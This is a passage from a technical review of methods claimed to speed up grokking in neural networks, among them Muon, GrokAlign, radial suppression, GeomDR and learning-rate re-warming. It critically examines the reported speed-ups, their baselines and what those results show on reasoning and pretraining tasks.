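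Wang cautions that this score is a coarse substitute for analysing individual neurons. The average would still look even if each neuron used a single frequency that differed between neurons. An even spectrum could also be left over from the random initial embedding. Wang argues against this because the embeddings changed by about 99% of their initial size with every optimiser. But weight decay would produce the same figure if it shrank an embedding to 1% of its initial size without changing its pattern. A network with such an embedding could still generalise, since Furuta and colleagues found that transformers can learn addition from random embeddings. Measuring the angle between the initial and final embeddings would settle whether the pattern changed.

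Janati and colleagues found a similar contrast in the hidden vectors just before the output layer. These vectors used the equivalent of 326 frequency patterns with Muon and 5 with AdamW. Patterns that depend only on the sum a + b held 28% of the power with Muon and 91% with AdamW. Keeping only those patterns gave 100% accuracy with either optimiser, but this does not show that the networks use the same algorithm. This filtering averages the hidden vectors over all pairs with the same sum, and Janati and colleagues show that even a lookup table of the training answers can pass such a test.

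A solution can be spread across frequencies without being spread across neurons. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. In their checks, every optimiser that led to generalisation, including Muon, produced the same Fourier-based algorithm. But both Muon and Adam concentrated it in part of the first hidden layer. With Adam, that layer used the equivalent of 154 of its 256 neurons, and the result with Muon was similar.

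Sager and colleagues instead rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same length before passing it to Adam, which spread the computation over nearly all the neurons. The network then used the equivalent of 254 neurons, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out network coped better when they deleted neurons at random, but the concentrated one stayed above 90% accuracy after they removed the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights, compared with 20% for the spread-out one.

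The concentrated network also learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network, largely by using neurons that had been almost idle. A new network trained from scratch took 1,410 epochs, so the spread-out network gained nothing from having already learned addition.

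## Constraining the geometry of hidden representations

Muon and AdamW produced networks with very different hidden vectors, but only as a side effect of how they update the weights. Other methods control the hidden representation directly by adding a loss term that limits how much the outputs change with the inputs, how long the hidden vectors become, or how many directions they occupy. All of these methods assume that memorising networks have a typical geometry and that penalising it should make generalisation come sooner.

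### Sensitivity to the inputs

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes GrokAlign, a method that acts on the network's Jacobian. The Jacobian is a matrix J with one row for each output and one column for each input value. Each entry measures how much its row's output changes when its column's input value changes slightly.

A ReLU network without bias terms is linear around almost every input, so its output for an input x is exactly Jx, where J is the network's Jacobian at x. Suppose x is (1, 0) and J has a single row, (2, 3). The output is 2, and the 3 contributes nothing to it, so the training loss provides no gradient that would remove the 3. But the 3 affects the output for nearby inputs. For (1, 0.1), the output is 2.3 instead of 2.

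GrokAlign adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared entries of J, averaged over the training examples. In the example this sum is 4 + 9 = 13, and replacing the 3 with 0 lowers it to 4 without changing the output for x. The remaining row, (2, 0), is a multiple of x. Walker and colleagues call a network normal-aligned when, at every training example, every row of J is a multiple of the input. They prove that, with a convex loss and a limit on the size of J, a network that can fit each example independently reaches its lowest training loss when it is normal-aligned.

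Calculating the whole Jacobian, J, would take a lot of compute, so the penalty is estimated by multiplying the transpose of J by a random vector and squaring the length of the result. On average, this equals the sum of the squared entries of J. One random vector per step was enough.

#### The link to lazy training

Walker and colleagues expect alignment to end lazy training sooner. They sum the rows of J to get a vector μ and track the inner product of μ and x during training. The product's rate of change depends on the loss gradients at the outputs and on the network's kernel. They assume that the output gradients stay constant once the network has memorised its data, so if the rate still changes, the kernel must be changing, which means that the network is learning features.

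This argument does not show that alignment causes feature learning. The theorem is for a network without bias terms, where the inner product of μ and x equals the sum of the outputs, whatever the direction of μ. It therefore gives a way to detect feature learning but establishes nothing about alignment. It also leaves out the gradient of the penalty itself, so the case for GrokAlign rests on its experiments.

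#### Comparison with Grokfast and ⊥Grad

Walker and colleagues trained feed-forward networks from ten random initialisations on each task. The table gives the average number of epochs needed to reach the stated test accuracy. Where some runs failed, the number of successful runs is in brackets.

| Task and threshold | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 95% | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 of 10) | 97 |
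| Sparse parity, 90% | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 of 10) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy, 80% | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error, 80% | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 of 10) | none | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61, 99% | 265 | 251 | none | 166 |

GrokAlign was the only one of the three methods that helped on every task, and all its runs succeeded. Its speed-up ranged from 1.5 times on XOR to about 20 times on sparse parity. Grokfast produced no statistically significant improvement on any task.

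The comparison is less fair to the other methods than it looks. Walker and colleagues chose Grokfast's settings from four combinations on a single seed, and ended up with a gain of 0.1 and an averaging factor of 0.8 on every task. With a gain this small, the filter hardly changes training.

The ⊥Grad runs also kept each task's weight decay, although the projection leaves little to counteract it. On modular addition, where the weight decay was 1, the weights may have shrunk too far for the network to learn.

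On XOR, a run counted as successful only if the network also stayed above 95% accuracy after the experimenters added random noise to the irrelevant input values. GrokAlign directly reduces sensitivity to such noise, so this criterion favours it.

A baseline with tuned weight decay might have matched GrokAlign on MNIST. Walker and colleagues used 1,024 images, initial weights four times the usual size, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. With a weight decay of 1, decay alone would shrink the weights back to the usual size in ln 4 / 0.001, or about 1,390 steps. That is 173 epochs at their batch size, fewer than GrokAlign needed with either loss. On modular addition, where the baseline already had a weight decay of 1, GrokAlign was only 1.6 times faster.

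### The length of the hidden vectors

*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* attributes the delay to hidden vectors that grow too long. This is naive loss minimisation again, seen in the hidden vectors instead of the weights. The paper adds a penalty on the length of each hidden vector h:

λ(‖h‖ − √d)²/d.

Here d is the number of entries in h, and λ is normally 0.05. A vector has length √d when the mean square of its entries is 1, which is roughly what it is at the start of training. A vector twice that long incurs a penalty of λ, whatever the width of the network.

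The idea behind the penalty is to split the gradient on h into two parts. The radial part lies along h and changes only its length. The angular part is at right angles to h and changes its direction. ⊥Grad makes the same split, but for the weights. The paper measures the radial share as

Φ = d × ‖radial part‖² / ‖whole gradient‖²,

which averages 1 for a gradient in a random direction. It then derives three predictions, and tests them mainly on a two-layer feed-forward network with 512 neurons per layer. The task is addition modulo 97 with half of the pairs for training, and there are five seeds.

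#### More angular motion

The first prediction is that the penalty will push Φ well below 1 and that useful features will form sooner as a result. Φ did fall to about 0.15 from the start of training, but the penalty's gradient is entirely radial and opposes growth, so it cancels much of the radial part by construction. The real test is therefore whether useful features form sooner.

The published evidence for the penalty's effect is inconsistent. According to one table, the hidden activations closely matched the expected cosine and sine waves by epoch 2,460 with the penalty and by epoch 34,200 without it. A figure caption in the same paper puts the match at epoch 4,100 with the penalty and reports a baseline that never matched them.

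#### Faster than weight decay

The second prediction concerns how the penalty acts on the weights. If h = Wx and h is much longer than √d, the average penalty is approximately

λ Tr(WΣWᵀ)/d,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. Ordinary weight decay shrinks W equally in all directions, whereas this expression shrinks it most in the directions in which the inputs are largest. The paper predicts that this will remove memorisation more efficiently.

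The network with the penalty generalised after 2,460 epochs on average, about six times faster than a network with a weight decay of 0.1, which took 15,540. With a simpler penalty on ‖h‖², which has no target length, generalisation took 15,000 epochs.

That last result counts against the explanation. The derivation replaces the new penalty with ‖h‖², so it applies at least as well to the simpler penalty, which was hardly faster than weight decay. If the penalty on length is better, the target √d or the choice of λ is probably the reason.

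A baseline with a weight decay of 0.1 is also slow to generalise. Truong and colleagues trained transformers on the same task with the same share of the pairs, and the models generalised about six times sooner with a decay of 1 than with 0.1. That gain is about as large as the one claimed for the penalty.

#### Flatter solutions

The third prediction is that the penalty will lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The paper measures this with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. The trace was 1.4 with the penalty and 42.5 in a baseline with a weight decay of 0.001. But that baseline never generalised, so the gap may only reflect the difference between networks that generalise and networks that don't. The network with a weight decay of 0.1 did generalise, and its trace was 3.2, much closer to the result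 with the penalty.

The paper calls this evidence correlational, because the penalty changes length, curvature and features at the same time. Some of its measurements also need checking. The same penalised network appears to generalise after 2,460 epochs in one table and 6,167 in another, which would reduce the speed-up from 6.3 times to 2.5 times. The paper also reports an effective rank of 443 for hidden vectors measured on a batch of 256 examples, although a matrix with 256 rows cannot have a rank above 256.

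#### Transformers and nanoGPT

The gain was smaller in a two-layer transformer trained on the same addition task, where the penalty cut the time to generalise from 8,000 epochs to 5,200, a 1.5-fold speed-up over five seeds. The transformer already rescaled its hidden vectors to a standard size inside each layer. Without that rescaling, a network with the penalty generalised after 14,500 epochs, and one without the penalty did not generalise within 100,000. Limiting the length of the vectors therefore seems to help, but the rescaling that is standard in transformers already provides much of the benefit. The modified transformers of Hampton and colleagues, which held the vectors to a fixed length, also fit this pattern.

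The largest test used nanoGPT, a small language-model design, with about 10 million weights. The model learned to add three-digit numbers written in reverse, with 80% of the examples used for training. The penalty cut the number of steps from 22,500 to 9,800 over three seeds, a 2.3-fold speed-up rather than a sixfold one. Each step took 9% longer, so training was about 2.1 times faster in elapsed time. On Shakespeare's text, where there is no delay to shorten, a small transformer performed slightly worse with the penalty.

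### The number of directions in use

A hidden layer with 128 neurons can vary in 128 directions, but most of the variation may lie in a few. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, measures this with the effective dimension

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …),

where each μ is the variance of the hidden vectors along one of their principal directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a D of 10. If one of the ten holds 91% of the variance and the others 1% each, D is only about 1.2.

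Kazanskii saw D fall before every case of delayed generalisation and built a penalty, GeomDR, to make it fall sooner. The penalty sorts the variances from largest to smallest and adds up those after the first d*. With d* = 16 and 128 neurons, it penalises variation in the 112 directions with the least variance. It normally starts only after the network has fitted its training data, at step 1,000 or 2,000, and gradually increases to full strength.

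The networks trained on 30% of each table. A run counted as successful when training accuracy was perfect and test accuracy stayed above 99.9% for ten evaluations in a row. The table compares the baseline with the best setting of the penalty, mostly over five seeds. Kazanskii counted failed runs as having used the full training budget.

| Network and task | Baseline steps | GeomDR steps | Speed-up |
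|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52.5 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39.4 |
| Feed-forward, rearrangements | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 |
| Transformer, rearrangements | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 |

Most of the 52-fold figure comes from the baseline, which had a weight decay of only 0.1. With a weight decay of 1 and no penalty, the feed-forward network learned addition in 27,200 steps on average, so GeomDR was only about four times faster. The standard deviation of those weight-decay runs was 43,900 steps, larger than the mean, so one slow run probably dominates the average and even the fourfold figure may be too high. Four runs of 5,000 to 8,000 steps and one of more than 100,000 would produce these figures. In that case, weight decay would usually be as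 fast as GeomDR, whose advantage would be that it never had such a slow run.

GeomDR makes each step slower, but on addition, training until generalisation still took 666 seconds instead of 12,952, about 19 times less. Estimating the variances from a random quarter of the training examples reduced the time further, to 277 seconds, without delaying generalisation.

The transformer results are much weaker. Kazanskii searched for the best target, then the best strength, then the best starting time, and so appears to have tested some settings more than once with the same five seeds. For rearrangements, one such setting took 68,000 steps in the first search, 48,900 in the second and 93,600 in the third. The reported 1.5-fold speed-up is based on the second search and a baseline of 72,600 steps, and is too small to distinguish from the variation between searches.

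#### Acceleration, delay and what causes them

A speed-up alone is weak evidence that effective dimension controls when a network generalises, because the penalty could help through a side effect. For example, shrinking all the hidden vectors together lowers the penalty without changing D, so the penalty could be helping by limiting their length. Many other changes to training also speed up grokking.

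Experiments that manipulate the dimension of the hidden representations in both directions would be much more convincing. If a lower dimension causes earlier generalisation, keeping the dimension high should delay generalisation in proportion to how high it stays. There would be no reason to expect this delay if the earlier generalisation came only from a side effect that helps training. Experimenters could compare the two interventions to check whether the time to generalise follows the dimension itself.

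Kazanskii reports delays and failures of a different kind, since GeomDR can only push the dimension down. In transformers with 64 entries per hidden vector, all five baseline runs on addition generalised, but only two of five did with a target dimension of 4. At 128 entries, one of five did. The penalty probably removed directions that the network needed. Weight decay also prevents learning when it is too strong. Both failures show only that a network needs large enough weights and enough dimensions to represent the task.

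Other results suggest that a low dimension is not the deciding factor. In baseline runs that generalised, the effective dimension of the last hidden layer had halved by step 19,100 on average, but the runs did not generalise until step 283,400. A tighter target did not speed up generalisation either. The feed-forward network on addition generalised after about 7,000 steps with a target of either 16 or 64, but took 17,000 with a target of 2.

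The radial penalty is a further difficulty because networks trained with it reportedly used more directions than the baseline and still generalised sooner. The two papers measure dimension differently, and the rank reported for the radial penalty cannot be right as described. But if both trends hold, the number of directions alone does not determine how soon a network generalises. The natural next experiment would use a penalty that keeps the effective dimension high without changing the length of the vectors.

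### Neural collapse and flatness

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) comes closer to such a test for two other properties, neural collapse and relative flatness. In neural collapse, all examples of a class converge to nearly the same vector just before the output layer, and the vectors of different classes form a highly symmetric arrangement. Relative flatness measures how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, after correcting for the scale of the weights.

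The correction is necessary because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights. If both weights are 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, and adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output to 1.1. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the output is also 1, but the same addition raises it to 2. Without the correction, the second network appears much sharper, although it makes the same predictions. The Hessian trace in the radial suppression experiments has this weakness.

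Neural collapse and flat solutions both appeared near the onset of generalisation, so observation alone could not show which mattered. Han and colleagues therefore changed each one separately. Networks generalised equally well whether the researchers encouraged or prevented neural collapse. Adding a regulariser that steered networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, even with architectures and datasets that normally show no delay.

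The result for neural collapse is convincing because neither promoting nor suppressing collapse made a difference. It also fits the timing, since collapse can appear while a network is still memorising, as Leon (2026) notes in a summary of that work in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. Han and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, neural collapse leads to relative flatness, which explains why the two so often occur together.

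The case for flatness is less complete. Preventing flat solutions delayed generalisation, but this does not show that making a network flatter would speed it up. Steering a network away from flat regions may also make training harder in other ways. And if a network eventually generalises despite the regulariser, flatness is necessary only if the network has become flat by then. Han and colleagues rightly call relative flatness only potentially necessary. Still, their intervention is better designed, because it creates a delay where there was none, rather than shortening an existing delay, which many other changes also do.

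### Regulating individual neurons

Leon's own experiments control how often neurons are active and which connections they use. The tasks are sparse parity and noisy XOR, in which some training labels are wrong. Leon added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to a feed-forward network, then removed them in different combinations to see which helped.

The most useful mechanism was homeostasis, which slowly adjusts, outside gradient descent, the threshold each neuron's input must exceed, so that the neuron is active on about 12% of examples. The second most useful was structural sparsification, which periodically switches off all connections except those with the largest weights, for example the top 35%. The other mechanisms had smaller or less consistent effects.

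One of those weaker mechanisms penalises correlations between the activities of different neurons, which should spread their variation over more directions and so raise the effective dimension. If a high dimension kept a network memorising, this penalty should have noticeably hindered generalisation. It had no clear effect of that kind, although it was weak, with a coefficient of 0.002. Homeostasis and sparsification instead limit how many neurons and connections take part in each prediction, which need not reduce the number of directions the network uses over the whole dataset.

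## Tests on larger models and ordinary training

Nearly all the speed-ups so far come from small networks on tasks that researchers chose because networks grok them. Experimenters can also delay generalisation on ordinary data by enlarging the initial weights, and larger transformers generalise late on some reasoning tasks even with standard settings. In most other training, performance on new data improves along with performance on the training data, so there is no delay to shorten and a method would have to help in some other way.

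### Delays that experimenters create

The MNIST tests of Grokfast and GrokAlign used about 1,000 images and initial weights four to eight times the usual size, following the approach of *Omnigrok*. A method that succeeds in this setup overcomes a difficulty that anyone training a digit classifier can avoid. To show a practical benefit, the accelerated network would have to beat an ordinary one trained on the same images from standard initial weights.

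Even on modular arithmetic, models do not always generalise late. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the range of model sizes that grok consistently narrowed as the modulus grew. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay with every one of the ten seeds. A method tuned on a small modulus may therefore have little delay to shorten on a larger one.

### The effective learning rate

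Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, connect grokking with a practical problem called primacy bias. A network that first trains on part of its data often generalises worse, once the rest arrives, than one that had all the data from the start. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that overcoming this bias takes the same process as grokking, because in both cases the network must replace features that fit the earlier data but generalise badly. These features come from the random initial weights in grokking and from earlier learning in primacy bias.

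They argue that the speed of this replacement depends on the effective learning rate, which is the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. The idea is exact for a network whose outputs stay the same when all its weights are multiplied by a positive number, as normalisation layers can ensure. If θ is the list of weights and η the learning rate, the effective learning rate is

η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and about η/‖θ‖ for Adam.

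If the weights of such a network double in size, moving them a given distance changes the outputs half as much, so the gradient halves. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as long and acts on weights twice as long, so it rotates them by about a quarter of the previous angle. Adam's steps stay roughly the same length, so they rotate the weights by about half the previous angle. If the weights grow during training, the network therefore changes more and more slowly, even at a constant learning rate.

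As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues rescale every layer's weights to their initial norm after each training step, which stops the effective learning rate from falling by itself. They also raise the learning rate again at chosen times and let it decline, which they call re-warming. The times can be set by a fixed schedule or by a statistical test that detects a sudden change in the loss.

#### Modular addition

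The first experiment used a small transformer, trained for a million steps on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117. Without normalisation layers, periodically rescaling the weights made the network generalise quickly with every seed. When the weight norm was free to change, the network needed strong weight decay to generalise quickly as reliably, and the learning rate had more influence than the decay. This suggests that weight decay speeds up grokking partly by making each step larger relative to the weights.

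However, a high effective learning rate was not always enough. Adding normalisation layers to the same transformer stopped the networks with rescaled weights from generalising at all. The new layers enlarged the inputs to the attention mechanism, which decides how much each symbol influences the others, and this made the mechanism hard to train. Networks with a fixed weight norm could not shrink their weights to compensate, as unconstrained networks could. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' own scale settings solved the problem.

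Lyle and colleagues also trained a network for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate. The network generalised soon afterwards when the rate peaked at 0.01, but not when it peaked at 0.001. This shows that the network could still learn the rule after a long period of memorisation. But the low learning rate had caused the delay, so the experiment does not show that re-warming works better than using a well-chosen learning rate from the start.

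#### Photographs and video games

In the most useful test, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs for 70 epochs with 10%, 50% or 100% of the training images, and then for another 70 epochs with all of them. With rescaling and re-warming, final test accuracy no longer depended on how many images the network had started with. Without rescaling, steps of similar size changed the hidden features less, and accuracy was lower. Leaving out re-warming also made the results worse.

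This is good evidence that a treatment for grokking can help on a task with no grokking. But the method only recovers what networks lose by starting with fewer images, so at best they match the network that had every image from the start. The method is useful when data arrive over time, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit when all the data are available at once.

Results were more mixed on Atari games, where the data keep changing because the network's play improves. In a standard set-up with 57 games, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate did better on most games than keeping it constant or resetting part of the network. However, it ended at about the same level as lowering the rate once, so raising the rate again seems to have added little.

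In a second set-up, the network updated its weights four times as often for the same amount of play. Repeatedly re-warming the learning rate improved performance in several of 20 games but made training unstable in others, including *Seaquest*. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and continuing at a low, constant rate gave large and more consistent improvements. Raising the learning rate can therefore help a network discard old features, but it also needs a long period at a low rate to perform well.

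### Multi-step reasoning

Larger transformers can show a long delay before they learn to combine facts. Suppose a model has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Oslo. To say where Ada's teacher was born, it must identify Ben without writing his name down. In 2024, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on such synthetic facts and found that this ability appeared only long after the models had fitted their training data. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the change as a more efficient circuit gradually replacing a memorising one, much as in the theory of Varma and colleagues.

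Even then, the models could combine only facts that had appeared in other two-step training questions, and failed on facts that had appeared only on their own. Wang, Yue and colleagues attributed this to the order of the computation, in which the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers look up the second fact. A fact used only in the lower layers during training may not be available in the upper ones.

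#### Adding synthetic facts

The delay also depends on the training data. According to *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025), models of this type need at least about 3.6 combined facts for each single fact to generalise slowly, and up to 18 to generalise quickly. Real data contain far fewer. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set, the ratio is about 0.5.

Abramov and colleagues used a language model to write additional facts and questions, some of them false, and trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The comparison task includes questions such as whether two places are in the same country. In the composition task, the model must follow a chain of facts. The table gives the accuracy on questions about facts that did not appear in any combined training question.

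| Task | Single facts | Combined questions | Accuracy without additions | Accuracy with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120, raised to 1,000 | 60, raised to 8,000 | 59% | 96% |
| Composition | 200, raised to 800 | 100, raised to 5,000 | 3% | 7% |

On comparison questions, accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking. Without the additions, the model fitted its training data perfectly and never improved further. On composition questions, accuracy did not rise late, although the model answered 93% of new questions correctly when their facts had appeared in other combined questions. The gains were modest when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs. These figures are from the best of three runs.

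The success is therefore narrower than a claim of up to 100% accuracy on real-world reasoning suggests. The model succeeded on yes-or-no comparisons, which require it to look up two facts separately, but failed on composition, which requires it to use the result of one step in the next. On comparison, the added data also increased the number of combined questions more than a hundredfold, so the higher ratio may not be the cause of the success. A control experiment could test this by adding as many examples while keeping the ratio at 0.5.

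#### Changing the form of the facts

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, addressed the failure on composition by changing how each fact was presented to the model. They used an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer and synthetic data with 200 entities and 20 types of relation. They presented every fact both in its normal form and with a placeholder symbol, which put its relation in the position that the second relation occupies in a two-step question. They added no extra two-step questions.

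With the original data, accuracy on facts that the model had seen only on their own stayed near zero. With the extra format it eventually became perfect, though still after a delay. Three further experiments showed what this required:

- When only the facts kept out of two-step questions appeared in the new format, the model failed on them.
- When all the other facts appeared in it but only some of these did, the model succeeded in part.
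- When there were no two-step questions in training, the model could not combine any facts.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the isolated facts to those the model has already learned to combine. Their result shows that generalisation does not always follow a flat test curve. With the original data, the model lacked a connection that more training did not supply, and a method that only speeds up training might not have supplied it either.

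#### Whether the wait is worthwhile

More varied data can also make the long wait unnecessary. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that reuses the same weights in successive layers on 40,000 synthetic facts. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, but its answers to two-step questions about 2,000 isolated facts became reliable only after a million. When they added training questions that used each isolated fact as both a first and a second step, the model reached the same kind of solution within 300,000 training steps.

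The researchers checked the solution by matching each model's hidden vectors at each layer to the entity they most resembled. In both models, the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers before the correct answer did. The two models also learned to use new facts equally well. The comparison of times is less direct because the added questions gave the second model practice with the facts that the original test had kept apart.

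When the added questions used the isolated facts only as second steps, test accuracy also rose late and looked like grokking. But the bridge did not appear in the middle layers, and the model could not combine new facts with old ones. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has learned to reason in steps. Even models in which the bridge did appear could use a new fact only as the first step, not as the second, without much more training or data.

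He, Zhang and colleagues believed that standard transformers, with separate weights in each layer, could not combine isolated facts. Venuto and Venuto's later result counts against this. In all three studies, the form and variety of the data determined whether the model generalised. None of the three tested an acceleration method, though Abramov and colleagues mention Grokfast as a possible way to reduce the compute needed for such long training.

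### Language-model pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of which it sees only once. It has no small training set to memorise, so grokking is hard to define. Two studies have proposed definitions and both found delays, but each measured something different from the delay in modular arithmetic.

#### A seven-billion-weight model

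In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each piece of text through only a few. Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

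Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on related training texts had levelled off, and the delay varied between groups of texts. Li and colleagues call this local grokking. During the delay, the routes texts took through the experts became more alike. This similarity had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with test accuracy in the four subject areas.

The sharp rises in accuracy are less surprising given how Li and colleagues grouped the questions. Each group contained questions that the model always answered correctly after a particular point in training, so the group's accuracy had to rise at that point. The high correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other.

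The definition of memorisation is a more basic problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it. In that case the low loss is a form of generalisation, and the delay is between learning to predict text and learning to answer questions, which differ in difficulty. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, point out that Li and colleagues also have no held-out version of the training task, and that their fine-tuning may have affected the results.

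#### Grammar in small language models

Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay within a single task. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text, and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A model is correct if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

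They divided the pairs by whether the crucial phrase, in its correct or incorrect form, appeared word for word in the training text. Pairs whose phrase appeared stand in for the training set, and the rest for the test set. For five types of grammatical contrast, the model with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the first group between 100 and 900 steps earlier than on the second. A sixth type showed no delay with any of three seeds. Random divisions into groups of the same sizes produced no comparable delays, so group size does not explain the result.

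Exposure may not explain it either. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner. The random divisions did not correct for this. The first group also included phrases that appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had reached 80% before it saw them. A better comparison would match phrases for word frequency and count only those the model had already seen.

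The training loss fell steadily throughout, so the model was still fitting its data when the second group caught up. An acceleration method applied only after the network has fitted its data, as Grokfast can be, would therefore have no obvious starting point.

### Ordinary training without a visible delay

Few published tests apply acceleration methods directly to ordinary language-model training. In one, the penalty on the length of hidden vectors slightly worsened a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, although it had helped nanoGPT learn addition.

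Softmax collapse is probably rare in such training, so corrections for it would have little effect. 32-bit arithmetic fails at a logit margin of 16.6, where the model gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about 6 in 100 million. A language model is rarely so certain, because most text could continue in several ways. Barron and colleagues themselves write that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

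They do report a related benefit in distillation, where a small or new network learns to reproduce another's probabilities. When the two networks are nearly identical, the standard calculation subtracts almost equal numbers and leaves a spurious gradient, which Adam can amplify. In a test on addition modulo 53, a copy of a perfectly accurate network drifted from the original and lost accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic, while an exact calculation prevented this. The benefit could matter in practice, but it doesn't involve delayed generalisation, and this test also used a small task.

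#### What Muon's use in large models implies

Among methods for accelerating grokking, Muon has the clearest place in large-scale training, since developers have used it for language models such as Kimi K2. Its adoption suggests that they find it efficient, which in pretraining usually means reaching a given loss with less computation. The model sees most text only once, so the loss on each new batch measures how well it predicts unfamiliar text. An optimiser can therefore lower that loss faster even when there is no gap between fitting the training data and generalising.

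In the earlier example with two weights, the training and test losses fall together if the two errors have the same relative importance in both. Training both weights at the same speed then lowers both losses sooner, even though there is no grokking delay to shorten. Muon could be useful in large models for this reason alone.

One test would compare models trained with Muon and AdamW at the same training loss. If the Muon model does better on new tasks, Muon has done more than speed up training as a whole. Another test could measure the lag between the two groups of phrases that Muckatira and colleagues defined. If Muon shortens that lag only in proportion to the rest of training, it has no special effect on late generalisation.

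The collapses that Janati and colleagues saw with Muon on a small task may not carry over to large models, because they came after the loss had been close to zero for a long time. A language model that sees most of its text once does not normally reach that state.

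## Whether the methods act on the same cause

The methods change different parts of training, and their designers explain the delay in different ways. If they all removed the same cause, we would expect them to affect the weights similarly and reach the same final solution. The table compares them on these points. A dash means there is no conclusive measurement.

| Method | What it changes | Works without weight decay? | Does the weight norm fall? | Delay after fitting | Same final solution? |
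|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | Not applicable | Yes, after an early rise | Shortens | Reference case |
| Holding the norm low | Size of the weights | – | Fixed | Nearly vanishes | – |
| Compact input codes | Form of the data | Yes | – | Vanishes | – |
| GrokTransfer | Embedding | – | – | Nearly vanishes | – |
| Grokfast | Slow part of the gradient | Yes | – | Shortens | – |
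| NeuralGrok | Weighting of gradient entries | – | – | Shortens | – |
| GROKtimizer | Momentum | No | – | – | – |
| StableMax | Loss function | Yes | No, it rises | Remains | Similar frequencies |
| ⊥Grad | Gradient along the weights | Yes | Nearly constant | Nearly vanishes | – |
| EGD | Speeds across directions | – | – | Shortens | – |
| Muon | Speeds across directions | – | – | Usually shortens | Results conflict |
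| GrokAlign, length penalty, GeomDR | Hidden representations | – | – | Shortens | – |

The weight norm falls under weight decay, stays nearly constant with ⊥Grad and rises with StableMax, so the methods do not share a falling norm. Few researchers have compared the trained networks that these methods produce. Without that comparison, a method that shortens the delay could be reaching the usual solution sooner or reaching a different one.

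### Evidence for and against five causes

The best evidence that a large weight norm delays generalisation comes from holding the norm fixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained a two-layer network normally on addition modulo 59, and it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. They then retrained it from the same initial weights and, once it had fitted its training data, rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The median time to 90% test accuracy was 1,492 steps at a multiple of 0.85, 4,077 at 1, 13,426 at 1.15 and 27,925 at 1.3. Over most of this range, raising the multiple by 0.1 roughly doubled the time.

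The size of each step relative to the weights, which Lyle and colleagues emphasise, explains little of this. From the smallest norm to the largest, the time rose nineteenfold, but Adam's steps became only about 35% smaller relative to the weights. Multiplying the learning rate by eight changed the time by a factor of 3.2 at most. Larger weights also produce larger logits, which could still be responsible.

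The experiment is better evidence that a high norm delays generalisation than that a low norm is a separate way to speed it up, because holding the norm low worked no better than a weight decay strong enough to produce the same norm. In a transformer with normalisation layers, where the size of most weights has little effect on the outputs, holding one group of weights at a larger norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Networks with StableMax generalise while their norm rises, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that a high norm delays generalisation.

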